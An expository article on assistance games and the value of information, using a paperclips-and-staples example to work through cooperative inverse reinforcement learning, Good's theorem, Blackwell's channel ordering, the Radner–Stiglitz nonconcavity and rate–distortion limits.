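# The value of communication for an assistant who does not know its principal's preferences

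## What is an assistant missing when it does not know what its principal wants?

An assistance problem is a decision problem in which an assistant, human or machine, acts on behalf of a principal without knowing exactly what the principal prefers. Both want the outcome the principal prefers, so they differ only in what they know about her preferences. The principal can reduce the assistant's ignorance by giving an order, answering a question, or going about her business while the assistant watches. Researchers in economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence have tried to measure how much such communication is worth and how close it brings the pair to the result a fully informed assistant would achieve.

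The no-communication value is the best the assistant can expect when it hears nothing from its principal. The full-information value is what it would expect if it learned the principal's preferences exactly before acting. Communication about preferences can be worth at most the difference between these two values.

### Ignorance without a conflict of interest

Economists have long studied the related principal–agent problem, in which the two parties want different things. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract by which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some of the decisions. If both pursue their own utility, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's interests. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, and the agent can spend resources on guarantees of good conduct, which they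 call bonding, but some loss usually remains.

In the standard versions of that problem, the agent holds the private information, about what the job costs or how hard he worked. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recall a special case in which the conflict disappears. If the agent is indifferent to risk and has enough money, the principal can sell him the project for a lump sum. He then keeps everything it earns, so he has every reason to run it well.

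In an assistance problem, the assistant already counts the principal's whole payoff as its own, so better incentives would change nothing and monitoring would waste money. The private information is the principal's knowledge of what counts as a good result. The closest theory in economics is the theory of teams. Radner (2018) describes a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information.

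Whether a machine shares its principal's payoff is open to dispute. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that misalignment in artificial intelligence comes entirely from what the machine does not know about the principal's aims, because a designer who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this in principle, but point out that a machine pursues the reward function somebody actually wrote, which may differ from what the designer meant. Once training has begun on the wrong function, the machine and its principal have a conflict of interest again. Conflict can also arise when a system has both a designer and a user. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if their objectives diverge, each may have reason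 to conceal preferences that could be used against them. The models of assistance leave out these conflicts and measure only the loss that ignorance causes, so a real assistant with faulty aims would lose more.

### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) formalised the problem as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models step-by-step choice, where the next state of the world depends, perhaps partly by chance, on the current state and the action taken. The hidden goal might be the destination folder that a computer user has picked from a finite set. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward by the user's measure. The user follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, which need not be a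 good one, and the assistant treats that pattern as part of its environment.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the person is a second player. She can choose her actions based on what the assistant will learn from them, so she can benefit from teaching it. Models of this kind are now commonly called "assistance games." Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyzes a version with many rounds, in which the principal observes a preference anew in each round.

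The 2016 definition has eight parts. The right-hand column illustrates each part with a small example from the same paper, in which the assistant makes office supplies. This simplified version leaves out the two items that the principal makes for herself in the original.

| Part of the game | What it stands for | In the office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how many paperclips and staples the principal owns |
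| A^H | the principal's actions | none that affect the stock |
| A^R | the assistant's actions | make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T | the transition rule: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | the stock grows by whatever the assistant makes |
| Θ | the possible values of the preference parameter θ, which only the principal observes | every number from 0 to 1 |
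| R | the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | the probability distribution from which the initial state and θ come | an empty stock, and θ uniform on [0, 1] |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | irrelevant, since the assistant acts once |

Play begins with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. The principal sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step both see the current state and act, both receive the same reward, and the world moves on according to T. A joint policy is a pair of rules, π^H for the principal and π^R for the assistant, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

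$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

A single J represents the payoff that the principal and her assistant share, so a principal in such a game has nothing to gain from misleading her assistant.

Both parties know P₀. The probabilities it assigns to the values of θ are the assistant's prior, its beliefs before it receives anything from the principal. When the principal sends a message or takes an informative action, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that the principal would have sent that message or taken that action if θ were the true value. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case in which the principal makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. An assistant that sees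 two staples moves from a uniform prior on [0, 1] to a uniform posterior on [0, 1/3), and its average estimate of θ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The assistant can make this update only if it knows the code, which here is the principal's rule for choosing what to make.

The same paper contains a proof that there is always an optimal joint policy in which the assistant's choice depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ, so it doesn't need to remember anything else. This greatly simplifies the value of communication, because a nod and a ten-page memo that leave the assistant with the same posterior in the same state are worth the same to the pair, apart from the effort of producing them.

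### Two reference points

The office-supplies example is small enough to work out by hand. If θ = 1 the principal cares only for paperclips, if θ = 0 only for staples, and at θ = 1/2 she values them equally. The assistant's three options pay

- 90θ for 90 paperclips,
- 90(1 − θ) for 90 staples,
- 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 for 50 of each, whatever θ may be.

The mixed batch is safe and also slightly more productive, since it contains 100 items and a specialised batch contains 90. But half of the mixed batch may be almost useless to the principal.

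Write r(a; θ) for the payoff of action a. The two reference points are then

$$V_{0}=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(a;\theta)\,],\qquad V_{\text{full}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a\,r(a;\theta)\,\big]$$

V₀, the no-communication value, and V_full, the full-information value, differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. For V₀, the assistant chooses one action and gets its average value over everything the principal might want. For V_full, it chooses an action for each θ, and the average is taken afterwards. V_full is never less than V₀, because an informed assistant can ignore what it knows.

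An assistant that knows only the prior can act as though θ were equal to its mean, 1/2, because each payoff is linear in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this result for the phase of the game in which the assistant acts alone. On average, ninety paperclips or ninety staples are worth 45, and fifty of each are worth 50. The assistant therefore makes the mixed batch, and V₀ = 50.

An informed assistant prefers paperclips as soon as 90θ exceeds 50, which happens at θ = 5/9. By symmetry it prefers staples when θ is below 4/9, and in the narrow band between these values it makes 50 of each. Paperclips are the right choice with probability 4/9, and over that range θ averages 7/9, so the payoff averages 70. Staples contribute the same amount on the other side. The middle band has probability 1/9 and pays 50. Altogether

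$$V_{\text{full}}=\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot 70+\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 50=\tfrac{610}{9}\approx 67.78$$

The difference is 160/9, or about 17.78, which is the most that communication could add in the example. An assistant that hears nothing gets about 74 per cent of what an informed one would get.

For an assistant that has received some communication, though perhaps not enough, the corresponding quantity is the remaining gap: the full-information value minus the payoff it actually achieves. Another name for it is regret against an informed assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a measure of this kind in their experiments, comparing a robot that acted on its inferred reward function with one that acted on the true reward function. In the office-supplies example the gap starts at 17.78 with no communication and reaches zero if the assistant ends up choosing as well as if it knew θ. (Other yardsticks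 exist, and they can rank the same assistants differently.)

The silent principal loses 17.78 on average, but her loss varies widely with θ. At θ = 0.5 she loses nothing, since she would have asked for 50 of each anyway. She loses 4 at θ = 0.6, 31 at θ = 0.9, and 40 at either extreme. People with strong preferences therefore gain the most from being understood, at least when the assistant's default is a compromise.

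A safe default, such as the mixed batch, is largely a substitute for information. Without the mixed batch, an assistant that knows nothing about θ must choose one product and can expect 45, while an informed assistant can still expect 67.5, so the gap widens to 22.5. The option of making some of each is therefore worth 5 to the uninformed assistant but only about 0.28 to the informed one. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately built something similar into their Minecraft game, where digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the house the player has in mind, but adding the final decorations requires specific information about it.

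The gap depends on the assistant's prior over θ as well as on the available batches. Suppose θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that the principal wants only paperclips or only staples. The mean is still 1/2, so the assistant still makes the mixed batch for 50, but an informed assistant would now get 90 every time, which makes the gap 40. If the prior is instead spread over the band between 4/9 and 5/9, the gap is zero, because every value the assistant considers possible calls for the same batch. The gap measures lost payoff, so uncertainty about θ increases it only when it leads the assistant to a worse choice.

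### What "full information" leaves out

Full information in this sense means only that the assistant knows θ. In the model of Fern and colleagues, an assistant that learns the goal faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where outcomes may still depend on chance, so the best it can do is choose well on average. They list full visibility of the world as a separate simplifying assumption that an extended model could drop. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops it. In its games, either party may see only part of the world, and the assistant may know things that the principal does not. Messages then also have to carry facts about the world in both directions, and comparing the assistant with one that also knows θ, but nothing more about the world, does not capture the value of those facts.

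A change to the office-supplies example separates the two kinds of ignorance. Suppose the assistant's machine jams half the time, whatever it is making, and produces nothing when it does. The best choices stay the same, but every expected payoff halves, to 25 without communication and about 33.89 with θ known, so the gap is now 8.89. The principal loses half her supplies to the jams, and telling the assistant her preferences would not recover them.

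The benchmark also depends on whether the principal's own behaviour may change. The informed assistant of Fern and colleagues does the best it can with a user whose habits, including bad ones, stay fixed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets both parties act as a single planner once the assistant knows θ, and calls the result the oracle value. Starting from the same situation, the single planner never does worse than the assistant with the fixed user, and it does better wherever the user's habits waste effort. In the basic office-supplies example, both standards give 610/9 because the principal makes nothing, but they differ once she has work of her own to do.

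## What is a message worth?

Most communication teaches the assistant something about its principal but does not reveal θ exactly. The value of information is how far a message moves the assistant from the no-communication value toward the full-information value, measured in the same units as the payoff.

### The formula and its bounds

An assistant that is about to receive a message m can plan ahead. For each possible m it works out the posterior over θ and picks the action with the highest expected payoff under that posterior. It does not yet know which message will come, so it averages these best payoffs over the messages, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts what it could expect with no message at all:

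$$\mathrm{VoI}=\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(a;\theta)\mid m\,]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(a;\theta)\,]$$

VoI is never negative. Let a₀ be the best action under the prior. The assistant can still choose a₀ after any message m, so its best expected payoff after m is at least that of a₀, and the expected payoff of a₀ averaged over all messages is V₀. VoI also cannot exceed V_full − V₀, the value of learning θ itself. No action yields more at a given θ than the best action for that θ, so the assistant's average payoff cannot exceed V_full. If a₀ remains a best choice after every message, VoI is zero, even if the messages change the assistant's beliefs substantially.

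Philosophers call the lower bound Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in a 1967 paper that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem needs conditions, and without them Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false". London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the main ones. The evidence must cost nothing, the agent's actions must not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, and the agent must later act as it now plans to. Its prior must also be a proper probability distribution. The office-supplies example meets all of these, since making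 paperclips does not change how much the principal likes them. (With two parties who each choose their own actions, extra information can do harm.)

London and Mohseni distinguish uncertainty about the world from an agent's uncertainty about its own values, and prove a new theorem for the second kind. An assistant's uncertainty about θ is of the first kind, because the principal's preferences are a fact about the world that the assistant has yet to learn, so Good's argument applies.

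The assistant must also read the message correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the value of information as an upper limit, which a decision-maker who combines signals badly will not reach. In the paper's model, a doctor receives an AI system's diagnosis and treats it as independent of her own, although both rest partly on the same test results. She counts the shared evidence twice, and for some degrees of overlap a weak system makes her decisions worse than they would be without it. An assistant could make the same mistake if it read a principal's e-mail and a calendar entry she had copied from it, and treated them as independent signs of what she wants.

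### One question about paperclips

Suppose the principal says only whether she wants more paperclips or more staples. If she says "paperclips", the assistant's posterior is uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. Ninety paperclips are then worth 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. The answer "staples" gives the same figure by symmetry. One bit therefore raises the expected payoff from 50 to 67.5, and this gain of 17.5 is more than 98 per cent of the available 17.78.

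The missing 0.28 comes from principals in the narrow middle band, who would have preferred 50 of each and who each lose at most 5.

The answer to a different question can carry just as much information and be worth nothing. Suppose the assistant asks whether the principal's preference is strong, meaning that θ lies below 1/4 or above 3/4. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the answer again carries one bit. But the assistant learns only whether her preference is strong, not which product she prefers. The mean of θ stays at 1/2 after either answer, so the assistant makes the mixed batch regardless.

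Now go back to the useful question, and let noise flip the answer with probability ε. When the assistant receives "paperclips", θ is in the upper half with probability 1 − ε and in the lower half with probability ε, so its mean is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\tfrac34+\varepsilon\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac34-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Obeying the message then yields 90 times this, or 67.5 − 45ε. The assistant should obey only if that exceeds 50, which requires ε to be below 7/18, or about 0.39.

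| Probability of a flipped answer | Information about θ, in bits | Payoff from obeying | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 63 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 58.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 54 | 4 |
| 7/18 | 0.036 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 47.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

At an error rate of 0.45, the answer is still right more often than wrong, but an assistant that obeys it does worse than one that ignores it. To avoid this loss, the assistant has to know how noisy the channel is. *The Blackwell Relation Defines No Lattice* (2014) makes the general point that an agent can maximise its expected reward only if it knows, or can estimate, both the prior and the channel. With that knowledge, the assistant can benefit even from a channel that is usually wrong. If noise flips every answer, it does the opposite of what it hears and earns the full 67.5.

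### Which of two channels is better?

A channel with an error rate of 0.1 is better than one with an error rate of 0.3. An assistant with the cleaner channel could flip each answer it receives with probability 1/4. Its answers would then be wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3, the same as with the noisier channel. It can therefore imitate anything an assistant with the noisier channel does, in any decision, so it never needs to do worse.

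In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved that this is the only way for one channel to be better across the board. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state the theorem for two channels with the same inputs, κ₁ and κ₂, written as tables of probabilities for each output given each input. Channel κ₂ yields at least as high an expected payoff as κ₁, for every payoff function and every prior, exactly when

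$$\kappa_1=\lambda\cdot\kappa_2$$

for some further channel λ that acts on the output of κ₂. Economists call κ₁ a garbling of κ₂. The imitation argument proves one direction. The other is much harder: if no amount of added noise turns κ₂ into κ₁, then some decision problem exists in which κ₁ earns more.

Many pairs of channels have no ranking in this sense. When the assistant is choosing a batch, asking about direction (paperclips or staples?) is worth more than asking about strength. The order reverses when the assistant is choosing between two machines for the principal. One makes 50 of each product, and the other makes 70 items of whichever kind she selects. The second machine averages 52.5, and neither answer about direction changes that average, so the answer is worthless. The answer about strength is worth 3.125, because the second machine averages only 43.75 for principals with weak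 preferences, and the assistant can order the first machine for them instead.

It is tempting to rank channels by mutual information, the number of bits by which a message reduces uncertainty about θ on average. A garbling never carries more bits than the original, so the measure agrees with Blackwell's ordering wherever that ordering applies. Elsewhere it can point the wrong way. Rauh and colleagues give an example that translates easily into assistance. With probability 3/8 the principal wants action A, with probability 1/4 she wants action B, and with probability 3/8 nothing the assistant does will matter to her. The right action pays 1. The assistant may look at one of two signals, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

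- After a 0, the first signal leaves it even odds that she wants A or does not care. After a 1, she wants B with probability 1/2.
- After a 0, the second signal leaves a probability of 3/4 that she does not care. After a 1, it is even odds whether she wants A or B.

The first signal allows an expected payoff of 1/2 and the second only 3/8. Yet with these probabilities, the second signal carries more information, about 0.66 bits compared with about 0.31. Much of that information identifies a principal who gains nothing from being identified.

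Bits do measure value exactly in at least one kind of problem. Amin and colleagues show that when the task is to report a probability for a yes-or-no fact, scored by the logarithmic rule, a signal's value equals its mutual information with that fact. Every shift in belief then changes the report and the score, whereas most small shifts would not change a choice among three batches.

The principal may also be able to make messages more useful by changing the code, without reducing the noise. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, a channel transmits one of its two inputs perfectly and corrupts the other a tenth of the time. Swapping which state of the world gets the reliable input raises the expected payoff from 1.4 to 1.45. Claude Shannon proposed an ordering of channels that allows recoding at both ends, but a channel that ranks higher in this ordering can still be less useful to some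 decision-makers (*Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, 2019).

### Why early improvements can bring no gain

Improving a channel from coin-toss accuracy to 60 per cent does not increase the principal's payoff, but the next ten percentage points raise it by 4. The payoff starts to rise when the error rate falls below 7/18 because the assistant's choice changes there, not because the channel changes abruptly. The mixed batch is best whenever the mean of θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and a noisier answer cannot move the mean out of that range. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the general case in the same way. With finitely many useful actions, each is best over a whole region of beliefs, and information that leaves the assistant inside the region where it started is worthless.

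Roy Radner and the economist Joseph Stiglitz had shown in 1984 that something similar happens even without such regions. Suppose the assistant can set the share of paperclips in the batch to any value a, and the principal loses (a − θ)². Write t = 1 − 2ε for the reliability of her answer, so that t runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a clean message. The assistant's best choice is the posterior mean, 1/2 + t/4 or 1/2 − t/4, and the message is worth

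$$\mathrm{VoI}(t)=\frac{t^{2}}{16}$$

Any reliability above zero now helps, but the first tenth of it provides only a hundredth of the total gain. The curve of gain against reliability starts out flat and gets steeper, so information has increasing returns, and economists would call its value nonconcave.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions under which the marginal value of information is zero when the channel's quality is zero. The original theorem assumes finitely many states and messages. The probability of each message must vary smoothly with the channel's quality as quality rises from zero. The decision-maker must also have a best action that changes continuously with quality and is the same after every message when quality is zero. With a nearly useless channel, the assistant does nearly the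 same thing whatever it hears, so it hardly matters which message arrives. The small adjustments it does make are around an optimum, where small changes have almost no effect on the payoff.

Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and messages, under stronger smoothness conditions, and give examples in which it fails. In one, two actions are tied at the prior. Removing the mixed batch from the office-supplies example creates such a tie, between 90 paperclips and 90 staples. Even the faintest hint then breaks the tie in the right direction, so the message is worth 22.5t however small t is. This exception is fragile, because if the prior mean differs at all from 1/2, the message is again worthless when its reliability is low enough.

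The other exceptions matter more for assistance, because they concern the kind of noise. If even a poor channel occasionally reveals the state with certainty, the first improvement has value. Suppose the principal's answer arrives intact with probability q and otherwise does not arrive, and the assistant can tell which happened. The channel is then worth 17.5q, with no flat stretch. Now suppose that a coin toss replaces every missing answer and the assistant cannot tell. At q = 2/9, the answers are wrong with probability 7/18. The principal's own answer gets through equally often in both cases, but the channel is worth 3.89 when the assistant can tell that an answer is missing and nothing when it cannot.

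Measuring information by t² instead of t makes its value in the quadratic example rise in a straight line, but Chade and Schlee reply that the new units apply to its cost as well. If the benefit starts out flat while the cost rises from the first unit, a small purchase loses money whichever units are used. They concede that their sufficient conditions are strong, but conclude that a fairly general model can hardly rule out the nonconcavity. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, found a condition on the channel alone, based on how quickly it begins to change beliefs, under which the first increment is worthless to every decision-maker.

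Whitmeyer disputes how the earlier work picks the channels. He fixes an amount of information, measured, say, by the expected fall in entropy, and lets the decision-maker use the best channel of that size for the decision. The value of information is then concave, and the first increment is always worth something. His proof relies on mixing channels. A decision-maker who uses a large channel half the time and a small one the other half gets the average amount of information and the average payoff, so intermediate amounts do at least as well as the straight line between the two. If an adversary picks the channel instead, small amounts are worthless at almost every prior.

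The office-supplies example supports Whitmeyer. A noisy answer with an error rate of 7/18 carries 0.036 bits and is worth nothing, while a 3.6 per cent chance of a clean answer, with silence otherwise, carries the same amount of information and is worth about 0.63. A principal who wants to be understood will pick her messages well, so his favourable case fairly describes what she controls. She doesn't usually control the noise, so the flat stretch, where extra information adds no value, remains a real possibility.

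### Bounds that hold for any payoff

Blackwell's theorem ranks channels across all decision problems but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure. Its value of information is the largest factor by which extra information can multiply the best expected payoff, over every possible assignment of non-negative payoffs to outcomes. A designer can calculate this value without knowing what the principal wants. If it is small, the information can't raise the best expected payoff by a large proportion, whatever the principal's preferences.

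In a single choice among three batches, the factor is at most 3. An informed assistant's expected payoff is the sum of three parts, one each from the occasions when it makes paperclips, staples and the mixed batch. Each part is no larger than the expected payoff from making that batch every time, and so no larger than V₀. The factor is exactly 3 if three equally likely kinds of principal each have a use for only one of the batches. By the same reasoning, a message with two possible values can at most double the payoff. In the example, the factors are only 1.36 for learning θ and 1.35 for the single clean bit.

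These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Giving the principal a fixed bonus of 50 lowers the ratio for learning θ from 1.36 to 1.18, while the difference remains 17.78. For a known prior and known payoffs, the difference is the better measure of a message's worth.

The main theorem of Berker and colleagues covers decisions with many steps. They list the outcomes that an informed decision-maker's strategy can reach, and draw a line between two outcomes whenever no uninformed strategy could reach both. They then give the outcomes weights, so that any set with no lines between its members weighs at most 1 in total. The greatest total weight possible is called the fractional chromatic number in graph theory. The value of the information is the largest such number over all informed strategies.

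For a decision-maker who remembers everything she has seen and done, the value of perfect information is always a whole number. For example, if a buyer cannot tell a good used car from a bad one, an inspection is worth 2, because buying the good car and refusing the bad one are different actions. Finding this value for a long sequence of decisions is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The problem becomes manageable when there are never more than a few situations that the decision-maker cannot tell apart.

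The whole-number rule fails when the decision-maker can forget. Berker and colleagues construct a problem with five equally likely cases arranged in a ring, where each case requires a choice that conflicts with the choices its two neighbours require. A decision-maker who forgets which case she is in can choose correctly in at most two of the five, while one who remembers can choose correctly in all of them, so memory multiplies the best achievable chance of success by 5/2.

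## How much must be said for the assistant to do as well as if it knew?

Even if the assistant knows its principal's code and sending messages carries no penalty, it may still fall short of the full-information value because the principal has too few messages to choose from, noise corrupts them, or they arrive late.

### One message per action

For a single choice, the principal never needs more messages than the assistant has actions. She can work out which action she wants and name it, and the assistant then earns what it would if it knew θ. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, make the same point about questions, that none is worth more than asking which decision is best. In the office-supplies example, three messages are enough, although θ can take infinitely many values.

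| Messages | Code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same message for every θ | 50 |
| 2 | cut at 1/2 | 67.5 |
| 3 | cuts at 4/9 and 5/9, naming the best batch | 67.78 |
| 3 | cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 | 66.67 |

In the last row, a poor three-message code has a lower payoff than a good two-message code. Cutting θ into equal thirds puts many principals who would gain from a specialised batch into the middle group, where the assistant makes 50 of each. With symmetric cuts, a middle message raises the payoff above 67.5 only if it covers a band narrower than 2/9.

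When the principal has fewer messages than the assistant has actions, Cohn and colleagues prove that no question with k possible answers beats the best question of the form "which of these k decisions do you prefer?" Their proof converts any question with k answers into one of this form. The assistant works out which action it would take after each answer, then asks the principal to choose among those actions instead. The payoff cannot fall, because the principal picks the best of the actions that the original question could have led to. For instance, an assistant that asks whether θ is below 1/3 will make staples after "yes" and paperclips after "no", for an average payoff of 65. If it asks "staples or paperclips?" instead, the cutoff moves to 1/2 and the average payoff rises to 67.5. The same method turns the code of equal thirds into the best three-message code.

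The value still depends on which k actions are on offer. A choice between 90 paperclips and the mixed batch is worth only 58.89 to the principal, because it leaves out everyone who wants staples.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that when an online shop shows a customer k products in a single round, the set that gives her the best expected pick is also the most valuable k-way question. The shop therefore doesn't have to trade off recommending products against learning what she wants. The result is robust to two common models of error in her answers. The shop can also build the set greedily, adding at each step the product that helps most. With non-negative payoffs, this guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best set's expected payoff, but the guarantee is weaker for the gain over silence. In the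 office-supplies example, a greedy assistant limited to two options starts with the mixed batch, the best single option, and then adds one of the others. Its expected payoff is 58.89, which is 87 per cent of the best pair's 67.5 but only about half of the possible gain over silence.

A series of yes-or-no questions can replace one long menu, since n answers distinguish 2ⁿ cases, but the questions can't just compare pairs of decisions. Suppose there are four possible decisions and the principal might rank them in any order. Two such comparisons can eliminate only two of the four, but she can identify her favourite in two answers if she is first asked which half of the menu contains it. Cohn and colleagues prove that questions about sets of decisions are always sufficient, but warn that people would struggle to answer them unless the sets match categories they already understand.

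Questions stop being useful once every remaining value of θ calls for the same action. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents a method for choosing tests that quickly confine the possibilities to one "decision region", rather than reducing uncertainty for its own sake. These regions can overlap, which makes the task easier. If the office principal would accept any batch worth within 5 of her best, paperclips will do whenever θ is at least 1/2 and staples whenever it is at most 1/2, so one error-free bit is enough for the assistant to choose.

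The number of messages becomes an obstacle when the assistant must choose a whole plan. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 10^400 possible goals. If they were equally likely and each called for a different house, a player would need about 1,330 bits to specify her goal.

### Choices on a continuous scale

An assistant that can set the share of paperclips to any number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many actions, so a finite list of messages cannot name them all. Take again the loss (a − θ)², with θ uniform on [0, 1]. With k messages, the best code divides the range into k equal cells, and the assistant picks the middle of the cell that the principal names. The squared error within a cell of width w averages w²/12, so the remaining loss is

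$$\frac{1}{12k^{2}}$$

The loss is 1/12 with no communication, 1/48 with one bit, and 1/192 with two. Each further bit doubles the number of cells and divides the loss by four. In *Quantization*, a survey of methods for representing continuous signals by a finite set of values, Gray and Neuhoff (1998) give the engineers' version, the "6-dB-per-bit rule", and trace the underlying formula to an 1898 paper on rounding. The loss quickly becomes negligible but never reaches zero. As *The Transmission Distortion of a Source as a Function of the Encoding* (1968) notes, a continuous quantity has infinite information content, so perfect transmission is impossible.

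Preferences usually have more than one dimension. If θ consists of d independent numbers and the assistant must match each of them, the principal has to send one more bit per number, or d more bits in all, to quarter the total loss. Identifying one of sixteen cells in each dimension takes 4 bits when d = 1 and 40 bits when d = 10. But only the dimensions that affect the choice count. For example, a principal with ten separate reasons for liking a warm or a cool room can name a single temperature.

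*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) shows what the best codes look like when a sender has many-dimensional information but only a few words. The sender and receiver share a payoff that falls as the receiver's interpretation gets further from the truth. In an efficient code, each word has a prototype. The sender uses the word whose prototype is nearest to what she means, and the receiver interprets each word as the best estimate given everything the sender might mean by it. The sender's rule divides the space of meanings into a Voronoi tessellation, a set of convex cells with straight boundaries.

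With two words and θ uniform on [0, 1], the only code that uses both words and satisfies these conditions cuts the interval at 1/2. When θ is uniform on a square, there are two such codes, up to symmetry. Cutting the square into left and right halves leaves a loss of 5/48 (about 0.104), while cutting it along the diagonal leaves 1/9 (about 0.111). The diagonal cut is therefore not the best code, even though neither party can improve on it by changing only its own rule.

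The best cells also depend on what principals usually want. In the simulations of Jäger and colleagues, common meanings were divided finely among words, while a single word covered a large region of rare ones. When the meanings filled a square and there were many words, the cells became roughly hexagonal. By direct calculation, a hexagonal cell has about 4 per cent less squared error than a square cell of the same area, so dividing each dimension separately gives slightly more error than necessary.

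### The rate–distortion limit

Claude Shannon found the general trade-off between the length of a message and the loss that remains. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, starts from a table of costs, one for each way in which a receiver might reproduce a symbol, and defines a function R(D), the rate a source requires when the average cost may be at most D. For an assistant, the cost of action a is the payoff it gives up by not choosing the best action for θ. The average cost is then the remaining gap, and the function becomes

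$$R(D)=\min_{p(a\mid\theta)}\ I(\theta;a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}r(a';\theta)-r(a;\theta)\big]\le D$$

Here I is the mutual information between the principal's preference and the assistant's action. The minimum is over all rules, including random ones, for choosing an action given the preference. No code with a rate below R(D) can keep the gap within D. A code can come arbitrarily close to R(D) if the principal encodes a long run of separate choices together.

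In the office-supplies example, the best batch is paperclips with probability 4/9, staples with probability 4/9 and the mixed batch with probability 1/9. R(0) is the entropy of this distribution, about 1.39 bits. Three messages of equal length would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average is shorter when the rare request for a mixed batch gets a longer description, because the two common requests can then have shorter ones. The assistant therefore needs fewer than 1.5 bits per batch to act as though it knew θ, although describing θ exactly would take infinitely many.

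Encoding many choices together saves only a little in the quadratic problem too. Compared with k equal cells, it saves at most about 0.25 bits per choice for the same loss, or cuts the loss by at most 30 per cent at the same rate. Each further bit per choice still divides the loss by roughly four.

These limits assume that the assistant can represent every distinction the principal draws. In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) drops that assumption for pairs of agents with unequal memory and derives a critical rate below which no protocol can preserve the sender's intent.

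### Repeating a noisy answer

If noise flips the answer to "paperclips or staples?" 20 per cent of the time, a single answer yields 58.5. If the principal gives the answer an odd number of times and the errors are independent, the assistant does best to follow the majority.

| Reports | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected payoff | Shortfall against a clean bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 58.5 | 9.0 |
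| 3 | 0.104 | 62.8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 64.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.020 | 66.6 | 0.9 |
| 19 | 0.0016 | 67.4 | 0.07 |

With repetition, the payoff approaches 67.5 but can never reach 67.78, because the assistant becomes certain of the answer to this question but learns nothing else about θ.

An even number of reports can end in a tie, and then it helps to have the mixed batch as a safe default. Two reports yield 60.1 because the assistant can make the mixed batch when they disagree. Without that option, adding a second report would not improve the result.

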